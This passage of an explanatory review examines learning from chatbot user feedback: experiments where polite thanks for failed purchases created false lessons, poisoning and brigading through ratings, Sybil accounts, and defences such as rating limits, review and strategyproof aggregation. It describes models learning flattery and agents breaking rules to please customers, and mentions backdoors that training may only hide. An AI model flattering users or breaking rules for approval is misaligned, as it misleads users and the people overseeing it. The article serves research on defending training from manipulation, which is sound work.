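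Most of the runs were in WebShop, a simulated online store where the model has to find and buy what a customer asks for. Kongsilp scored the models from 0 to 100 on 50 shopping tasks they never practiced. The models started at about 13, mainly because they completed a purchase on only 19% of the tasks.

The table shows the average score after 14 days with different judges, usually over five runs. The "plain" customers reacted directly to the result or stayed silent. The "realistic" ones could also be vague, or polite about a failure.

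| Who chose the lessons | Customers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The store's record of whether the purchase was right | Plain | 63.2 |
| The customer's stated verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| The model itself, without the customer's reaction | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the customer's reaction | Plain | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | Plain | 14.2 |
| A separate reader of reactions, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 |
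| The same, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 |
| The same, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 |

Models that judged themselves improved quickly and then got worse. In the year-long runs, where they also heard from the customer, their average score peaked at about 52 on day 6 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five runs at zero. A single run that used the store's record stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week to the end. The choice of judge may not explain the whole gap, because every other judge's runs also included second attempts at failed tasks and extra training on the results.

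When the customer's verdict was read perfectly, the runs produced no false lessons but very few lessons overall, at most seven per run in two weeks. Three of the five runs still reached 54 or higher, while the other two barely improved.

### Thanks for a failed attempt

The separate reader was another small model that saw the customer's request and reaction but not the result. Nightly training never changed it, so the shopping model couldn't influence its own judge. Version 1 worked fairly well with plain customers. Kongsilp then introduced the realistic ones, some of whom thanked the model for trying and left with nothing.

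Version 2 wrongly counted this as success. After the model failed to buy a pair of loafers, one customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and said they would leave it for now. The reader gave that message its top score, and the failed attempt was used as a lesson.

Three of the five runs learned from one to three such failures on the first night. Their scores dropped to 3 or below by the next day and never recovered. A run with a separate reader had at most six lessons on its first night, so a single failure could make up most of the training. Once a model had learned to stop buying, it failed more often, and customers responded politely to those failures too. In the end, at least 96% of the lessons in these runs were failures.

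Version 3 first checked whether the reaction clearly judged the result, and ignored it if not. On recorded reactions, it counted 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. But it recognized only 59% of plain acceptances, compared with 70% for version 2. The true error rate on complaints and give-ups is probably higher than 1.0%, because the guide for labeling version 3's training data included an example almost identical to the loafers message.

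With version 3, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth collapsed after learning from one polite give-up. By day 60, the other four had also fallen, to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. They were getting only about two lessons a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

Across 97 two-week runs in the store, the share of failures among a model's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher share of failures always went with a lower score. Kongsilp acknowledges that the figure is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can only supply failures. The correlation also weakens to −0.61 without the runs judged by the store's record, which had no false lessons and all scored about 63.

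The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13 runs, only one ended below 28, and the model in that run had never learned from anything.

### Customers who couldn't see the result

The store's customers always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database the customer never sees. A Gemini model played the customers. They thanked the agent sincerely, and version 3 interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures.

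This can happen even when approval is a fairly good sign of success. In the retail part of the test, before any training, version 3 detected approval after 50% of successful tasks and 6% of failed ones. The larger model initially completed about 11% of retail tasks. At those rates, 110 of 1,000 customers would get what they needed, and 55 of them would approve. About 53 of the other 890 would also approve, so almost half of the examples the model learned from would be failures.

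Feedback from airline customers was even more misleading. Version 3 detected approval after 30% of failed tasks but only 6% of successful ones. In some of these tasks, the agent was supposed to refuse the request. Customers are probably more likely to thank an agent that breaks the rules for them than one that refuses. Similarly, users of Meta's assistant rarely sent a heart after a refusal.

After the larger model learned from customers' reactions for 30 days, its overall success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. The rate also fell, to 13%, when the model learned only from real successes, perhaps because about three-quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant. The smaller model did slightly better when it learned from customers' reactions than from the true results. The experiment therefore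 shows clearly that uninformed thanks produced false lessons, but how much damage those lessons did is less clear.

### When a reaction carries information

A user's reaction can teach a model whether it succeeded only if the user knows the result and the reaction reveals it. The airline customers didn't know the result, and the loafers customer knew it but chose to be kind about it. Programmers often meet both conditions because they can test the code and must then keep or replace it.

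Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) built on this at Tencent in *Echo*. Their system uses the code a programmer eventually leaves where the model made a suggestion, rather than ratings. They trained a code-completion model to produce that final version, shortened to the part the programmer needed at the time. Over five months of refining the process, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and it rose by a similar amount among users outside the company.

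Tencent's team also had to keep its model from doing too little. The model should sometimes suggest nothing, but too many examples of this made it "lazy," so the team limited them to about one for every ten examples with code. The team notes another weakness: the code people keep may be a quick workaround rather than a good solution.

In ordinary conversation, a specific correction can give a model information that a thank-you doesn't. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer and asked models to improve the answer with or without seeing the objection. A Gemini model fixed the problem 70% of the time without the objection and 89% with it. A much smaller Qwen model fixed it 26% of the time without the objection and 53% with it.

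When only the Gemini answer written with the user's feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time. A developer who relies on such a judge could conclude that user feedback is worthless. But another AI labeled which problems were fixed, and on real conversations its labels agreed only weakly with those of human checkers. They agreed much better in a second experiment with planted errors, where feedback also helped.

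Even an informed correction may not apply to other users. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference, not pointing out a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified only 48% of the feedback as relevant to everyone asking the same question. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each message into necessary fixes, optional refinements and parts with nothing reliable to learn, and trains on the fixes and refinements separately.

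### Tests with hostile users

Kongsilp's customers could be vague or too kind, but none set out to mislead the model. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss hostile users, and Tencent's team filtered out malicious code without testing whether anyone could get past the filter. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports steady gains over repeated rounds of use and retraining, but its models learned from text games in which the reported result of a move was always accurate.

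*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) studies a setting closer to an open chatbot. Its method shows the model a user's next message and measures how that changes the probability the model assigns to each word of its earlier answer. Training then shifts the model toward the new probabilities. After one round on 14,000 real conversations, the gains were mostly modest. One Qwen model's win rate on a test of answer quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%.

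The method barely changes the model when the next message is unrelated, which should help with careless users. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it can't distinguish helpful signals from adversarial ones by itself. When they trained a model on a single simulated user, judges preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after only 50 exchanges. They then reversed the user's preferences, and the model quickly adapted. A troll could presumably change the model just as fast if nothing else limited the updates.

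Two of the 2026 studies included hostile users, though none who gave false ratings. In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), another model played users who kept trying new ways to make a chatbot break its instructions. Continual updates raised the chatbot's success rate at following those instructions from 27% to 75%. An automatic checker decided the rewards, so the attackers couldn't mark a bad answer as good. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) found that attacks through ordinary chat succeeded more often when the model kept learning during the session, although screening users' messages flagged every attack in time.

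## Which moderation mechanisms carry over to model training, and which fail

The mechanisms that kept forums usable each depended on something forums already had, such as accounts with long histories or pages that many people read. Chatbot ratings often lack these, so developers have to supply them another way or do without.

| Mechanism | What it relied on | What chatbot feedback supplies | Verdict |
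|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity and reputation | A long record for each account | Accounts, but few ratings from each | Works for frequent raters |
| Barriers to entry | A cost that honest people will pay and attackers won't | Logins, phone numbers, subscriptions | Carries over, but loses honest ratings |
| Rationed votes | Roughly one account per person | An easy limit per account | Carries over, but weak on rare topics and against fake accounts |
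| Review of votes | People willing to judge the same item again | Almost no second opinions | Carries over if the developer arranges them |
| Undoing | Separate contributions and saved versions | Saved versions of the whole model | Fails for single ratings |
| Public records and peer policing | Members who can see what others do | Private ratings | Mostly fails |
| Agreement across groups | Opposing groups rating the same items | Almost no shared items | Works on a shared set of answers |
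| Separate communities and personal filters | Separate spaces, or software that each reader controls | One model for everyone | Works for local or personal versions |

### Most answers have only one rater

Many people judge the same Slashdot comment, but a chatbot writes each answer for one person, and usually nobody else sees it. If that person gives it a thumbs-down, the answer may be bad, or the person may be hard to please or a troll. More ratings of the same answer would help to tell these apart, but chatbot feedback has almost no rater overlap, meaning that two people rarely rate the same answer.

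Companies that pay raters can check them with "golden questions," whose answers the company already knows, or by asking them the same question twice. Cai and Li point out that these checks don't suit live chat, because the developer can't choose what users ask or require them to rate again.

Having more users doesn't help by itself. In exploratory tests, Ilagan's method of correcting trolls' labels became more reliable when more users were assigned to each message. But when the number of users per message stayed the same, adding users made the method less reliable, presumably because each person labeled fewer messages. If 200 messages need five labels each, 50 users would supply 20 labels each, while 500 users would supply only two each. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is an extreme case of a large crowd.

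A developer can create overlap by showing the same answers to a smaller panel whose members each rate many of them. The panel would need invented prompts or conversations that users had agreed to share. Its members would also have to guess what the original user wanted, so a panel is better for checking a sample of users' ratings than for replacing them all.

### Reputation needs a record

Slashdot and Community Notes gave people influence based on their past behavior. Chatbot users also have accounts, and BlenderBot 3's users were consistent enough for their past behavior to be informative. But this mechanism is hard to apply to chatbots because most people rarely rate anything. At the rate Meta's users gave Love reactions, someone who received ten messages a day would give one about every 100 days.

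A developer could also judge people by what they write to the chatbot, which supplies far more data. But many hostile BlenderBot 3 users rated its answers honestly, so rudeness is a poor reason to ignore someone's ratings. This approach also requires keeping a record of each user's conversations. The developer could replace names with random codes and still link each person's ratings, but the conversations themselves may reveal who the person is.

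A patient attacker can also build up a good reputation and then exploit it. For example, someone could rate recipes honestly for a year and then lie about one company. Keeping a separate reputation for each subject would limit the damage, but each one would be based on only part of a rater's already short record.

### Barriers and the Sybil problem

Reputation and vote limits both depend on it being hard for one person to control a hundred accounts. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that in a peer-to-peer system, where computers deal with each other directly, one party can always pose as many if no central authority certifies identities. The only exceptions require unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having equal resources. If getting a new identity requires solving a puzzle, for example, someone with 100 times the computing power of others can get 100 identities.

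Douceur's result doesn't mean that a chatbot company's defenses must fail, because the company is a central authority. But the company has to certify that accounts belong to different people, because ratings alone can't prove it. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must give each person exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for this. About half of the papers the survey covers either recommend certification or describe the problem without solving it.

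Phone numbers are a weak form of certification, since a group could buy enough of them to manipulate a Community Note for an estimated $30. Government identity documents would be much stronger, but people would have to attach their legal names to a service they use for private questions, and those without documents would be excluded. Even perfect certification wouldn't stop a brigade of real people, such as the voters who flooded the rec.music.white-power vote without needing fake accounts.

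Barriers also drive away honest contributors, as happened when the hobby wikis began requiring accounts. Unlike the wikis, a chatbot's developer can let everyone use the chatbot and rate its answers, but train only on ratings from accounts that have been active for some time. Users don't have to do anything extra, so this should drive away fewer honest contributors.

Newcomers may not want the same things as established users, and a model trained only on established users' feedback would never learn what newcomers want. The developer could still have reviewers look at the answers newcomers complain about. A harder problem is that programs can now hold ordinary-looking conversations for months, so an old, active account is becoming weaker evidence of a real person.

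### What a limit on ratings can do

Suppose honest users give a chatbot 100,000 ratings, with no user giving more than 20, and 50 hostile accounts give 1,000 each. The developer then counts at most 20 ratings from each account.

| Situation | Hostile ratings counted | Honest ratings counted | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50,000 | 100,000 | 33% |
| Limit of 20 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
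| Limit of 20, with every hostile rating on one rare topic | 1,000 | 200 on that topic | 83% |
| Limit of 20, but 2,500 hostile accounts | 50,000 | 100,000 | 33% |

The limit works very well against a few people who rate constantly about everything. It does little to protect a topic that honest users seldom ask about, where the same 50 accounts still outnumber them five to one. With 2,500 accounts, the attackers regain the influence they had before the limit. Even the 1% in the second row may not be safe, because Hillel and colleagues' false financial news changed a model's answers at about that share.

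A second limit, of one counted rating per account on each topic, could help with rare topics. The 50 accounts would then supply 50 of the 250 ratings, or 20%. But somebody has to decide where each topic ends, and an attacker who wants to spread a false claim about a company could get around the limit by bringing it up in questions about pensions, news and homework. A limit also discards work from the most dedicated honest raters, who may be the best ones.

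The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal to accept them, tightened its limits on submissions on October 1, 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that AI tools have called into question the practical limit on how fast people can produce papers. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

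Each submitter may now send in two papers a month. In a summary on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) adds that rejected papers count toward the limit, but papers submitted by a co-author don't. Counting rejections is a good idea, because anyone who submits junk uses up a chance to submit something better. The exemption for co-authors is easier to exploit. On the blog *In the Dark*, telescoper (2026) predicts that large collaborations will get around the limit by having different members submit their papers, much as the attackers in the example used extra accounts.

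arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. The author cap produced no visible fall in submissions in its first month, though submissions vary with the season and nobody knows how many would have arrived without it.

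The limit can stop a few people from taking up a large share of the moderators' time. It probably doesn't affect most researchers, and the total can keep growing as more people submit one or two papers each, so a rising total doesn't mean the limit has failed. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. A limit on chatbot ratings would serve a similar purpose, since it controls how much each account counts but can't make the ratings better.

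### Checking ratings before they count

Meta-moderation came too late to help the comment that a moderator had treated unfairly. A developer who collects ratings in batches can avoid this problem by reviewing them before using them to train a model.

Slashdot showed its reviewers the moderator's label, but a developer should hide the user's rating and ask reviewers to judge the model's answer for themselves. Paid crowdworkers could do this, since they did similar work for BlenderBot 3.

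Reviewing every rating would be expensive, and a small random sample would miss most careful attackers. If reviewers check 2% of ratings, an account with 20 ratings has about a 33% chance of having at least one checked. At 10%, the chance rises to 88%. But one disagreement is weak evidence of an attack, since reviewers and honest users often disagree. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on rare topics, where a few ratings can have a large effect, and on accounts that keep rating the same subject.

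The main objection is that the reviewers' preferences may replace the users'. If the developer keeps only the ratings that reviewers agree with, the public has very little influence. It would be fairer to have reviewers remove clearly false ratings, such as praise for an insult, and leave matters of taste alone. Language models could do the reviewing cheaply, but their bias toward flattery makes them a poor choice.

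### Why a rating is hard to take back

Wikipedia's editors can usually undo vandalism with less effort than it took to commit, but a developer may have to retrain a model to remove the effect of a false rating that took a second to give.

Deleting a false rating from the company's records doesn't change the model, because training has already adjusted the parameters. Subtracting that adjustment later wouldn't fully remove the rating's effect. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the rating also slightly changed every later step.

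The reliable way to remove the effect of false ratings from a model is to return to a version saved before it was trained on them and repeat the training without them. The developer needs that version, the rest of the data, and a list of the ratings to leave out. Compiling the list is often the hardest part, even with software that traces unwanted behavior to its likely sources.

Repeated updates make this harder still. A developer that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, will have released about 33 more by the time it discovers a week-old fault. The fault may have influenced the answers people rated in those versions, and leaving out the original false ratings wouldn't remove that influence. To be sure of removing it, the developer would have to discard the whole week's feedback, including the honest ratings.

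Training the model to stop a bad behavior is quicker, but it may only hide the problem, as with the backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues studied.

A developer could also keep new training separate from the original model. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) uses LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Hao and Duan chose it to save money, but it would also let a developer discard the additions and recover the original model. This works best when each batch of feedback has its own additional parameters. If all batches train the same ones, removing a single batch is as difficult as before.

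Wikipedia editors can revert a bad edit after it appears, but most developers have to catch bad feedback by inspecting it before training. Preference data loses value during the delay, but waiting a few days seems reasonable for a general chatbot, since its developer may have no good way to remove a mistake later.

### Hidden ratings prevent herding and correction

Chatbot users can't see each other's ratings, so they can't copy them, as Reddit's voters did after a planted downvote. But they also can't notice an unfair rating and cancel it out.

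Publishing every rating would reveal private conversations and let attackers check which of their accounts' ratings still counted. It could also expose raters to harassment, a risk that came with publishing voters' addresses on Usenet.

Letting users report each other's ratings would invite the kind of mass reporting that Seering describes. A developer could instead give outside researchers a delayed sample of ratings, with the consent of the people who wrote the conversations. That would allow some independent checking, but far less than Wikipedia gets from thousands of editors who each watch the articles they care about.

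Public complaints can do part of this job, as they did when ChatGPT became too flattering. They work best for faults that are funny or obvious in a screenshot. A chatbot that encourages a few lonely people in a bad decision may never be reported, because those people are the least likely to complain.

Visibility alone isn't enough, as Usenet and Croatian Wikipedia showed, so outside researchers would also need some assurance that the developer would investigate what they found.

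### Agreement between opposing groups

Community Notes depends on raters judging the same notes, so a developer copying it would need a panel of people from different groups to judge a common set of answers. A reward model could then learn to predict how each group would react to new answers, as Li and colleagues proposed for AI-written notes.

Rewarding answers that opposing groups both like could reduce one kind of flattery. Someone on the left may like an answer that praises left-wing views, and someone on the right may like the opposite, but neither answer would do well with both groups. It wouldn't help with flattery that pleases everyone, such as calling every question brilliant.

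The method also suits some subjects better than others. It makes sense for a summary of a political controversy, where an answer that only one side accepts is probably missing something. It makes much less sense for code, which a program can test, or for a poem, where people have no need to agree. In medicine, two political groups could make the same mistake. A developer would have to decide which disagreements matter for each subject, and that choice would affect what the model learns.

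### Rules that make lying pointless

A developer could combine ratings in a way that gives people no reason to lie, instead of looking for dishonest raters. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand how their ratings are combined. It recommends replacing averages that work like a Borda count. Fleisig and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of arena rankings to this kind of averaging.

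Using the median, or middle value, can limit the effect of one person's exaggeration. For example, five people might say how much a chatbot should value brevity, with honest answers of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Both the average and the median are 4. If the last person says 100 instead of 6, the average jumps to 22.8, but the median is still 4.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies this idea to preference training. The method estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Under certain assumptions, people then have little to gain from lying. This gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons from everyone. Chatbot users who rate a few answers a year provide far too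 few comparisons for this to work well.

The median also depends on each person having only one account. Six fake accounts that all submit 100 would outnumber the five honest people and move the median to 100.

A training method can be fully strategyproof, meaning that no one gains by lying in their feedback, but this can make the result much worse. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that, without extra assumptions, any such method may give *k* people only 1/*k* of the average benefit they could have had. This follows from a classic result in voting theory that a strategyproof method must either follow one person's wishes or limit itself to two fixed options.

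*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes two strategyproof ways to combine preferences. One is to hold a separate vote on each question the model will face. Voters choose only a direction, so they can't exaggerate, and a false vote can only push that answer away from what the voter wants. The other is to pick a participant at random and follow that person's preferences. The paper proves that a single model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery.

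The lottery is useful in an open system because a group with 1% of the accounts gets 1% of the influence. But the proofs assume the developer already knows how each participant would decide every question. They also assume preferences add up in a simple way across the features of an answer. In practice, chatbot users reveal their preferences on only a tiny fraction of questions, and a model can't always change one answer without affecting others.

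Hao and Duan's method rewards accuracy instead. Their main example is a navigation app that asks drivers which of two descriptions of the traffic is correct. Road sensors later show who was right, and the app gives accurate drivers more weight next time. Hao and Duan prove that drivers do best by answering honestly under this method. The total loss from not knowing in advance which driver is most accurate grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round approaches zero. They also prove that the median doesn't achieve this, because it never gives full weight to the most accurate person.

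This is the most practical of these proposals when the correct answer eventually becomes known, such as when someone runs a program's tests. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has nothing like the road sensors. No later evidence will show whether a condolence letter was too formal. The proof also assumes that people want more influence or pay, but a troll may be happy to lose both after one successful lie.

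For matters of taste, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. In the simplest version, two people who independently give the same answer both earn a reward. This requires at least two people to answer the same question, and a brigade could earn the reward by agreeing on a dishonest answer. Payments would also give people another reason to open fake accounts.

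Even a perfect rule against lying doesn't address honest bias. It encourages people to report what they want, but some people sincerely want a chatbot to insult a minority, and many sincerely enjoy flattery. Votes for a flattering comment on a forum move it up the page, whereas a model trained on such votes produces more flattery, which people then reward too. Honest bias can therefore do more harm in training than it did on most forums.

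### Personal models and existing communities

A chatbot's closest equivalent to a Usenet killfile is a set of preferences that applies to a single user. With such preferences, a troll could spoil only their own version of the chatbot, and someone who likes short answers could have them without imposing them on others.

Personalized versions of a model suit choices of style, but they are a poor way to handle flattery, because the only check on each version would be the user it is being trained to please. Safety rules and factual accuracy should therefore stay in the shared model, where one user's ratings can't change them.

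Communities offer a middle ground between one model for everyone and one for each person. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should work with existing communities of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of people. It is a position paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. By its definition, the members of OpenAI's developer forum are a community, but ChatGPT's users are not, because they don't share an identity, rules or lasting goals.

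Averaging conflicting preferences can produce a model that suits nobody. If half of a chatbot's users want 100-word answers and the other half want 1,000-word answers, a 550-word answer will disappoint them all. A community can discuss such a conflict and find a better solution than the average.

In one hypothetical example, members of a mental health forum can't agree on which topics are harmful. After a discussion, they decide to put warnings on posts about past struggles but remove posts that encourage people to harm themselves now. Researchers could build that distinction into a moderation model. Researchers would have had trouble finding it in thumbs-up ratings, which don't include reasons.

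Another of their examples shows how discussion might protect honest people who disagree with the majority. Volunteers rate how badly a sidewalk is damaged, and some consistently rate uneven pavement differently from the others. A filter might treat them as careless or hostile. In the example, a discussion reveals that they have experience with different mobility devices, so the researchers add separate ratings for each type of device.

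Both examples are plausible but invented, and the paper reports no test of whether a model trained this way would be better. Zent and colleagues admit that open discussions can attract bad actors who poison the data, and that organizers and frequent posters may drown out people who mostly read. They also admit that some communities would be unsuitable, and that others are tired of researchers and should be free to refuse.

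One proposal is for researchers to start with a community's written rules before consulting its members. Croatian Wikipedia is a warning about this approach, because on a captured site the rules and the way moderators apply them may reflect what the captors want. A developer would need to check who wrote the rules, whether members can change them, and what former members say about the community.

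It is also unclear how to combine many communities' preferences in one general chatbot. Zent and colleagues note that one community might write principles while another supplies examples, and that the principles and examples might conflict. Someone would still have to choose which communities to include and how much each should count. Their proposal is therefore more convincing for a tool that serves one community, whose members can see the results and complain about them, than for a chatbot that serves everyone.
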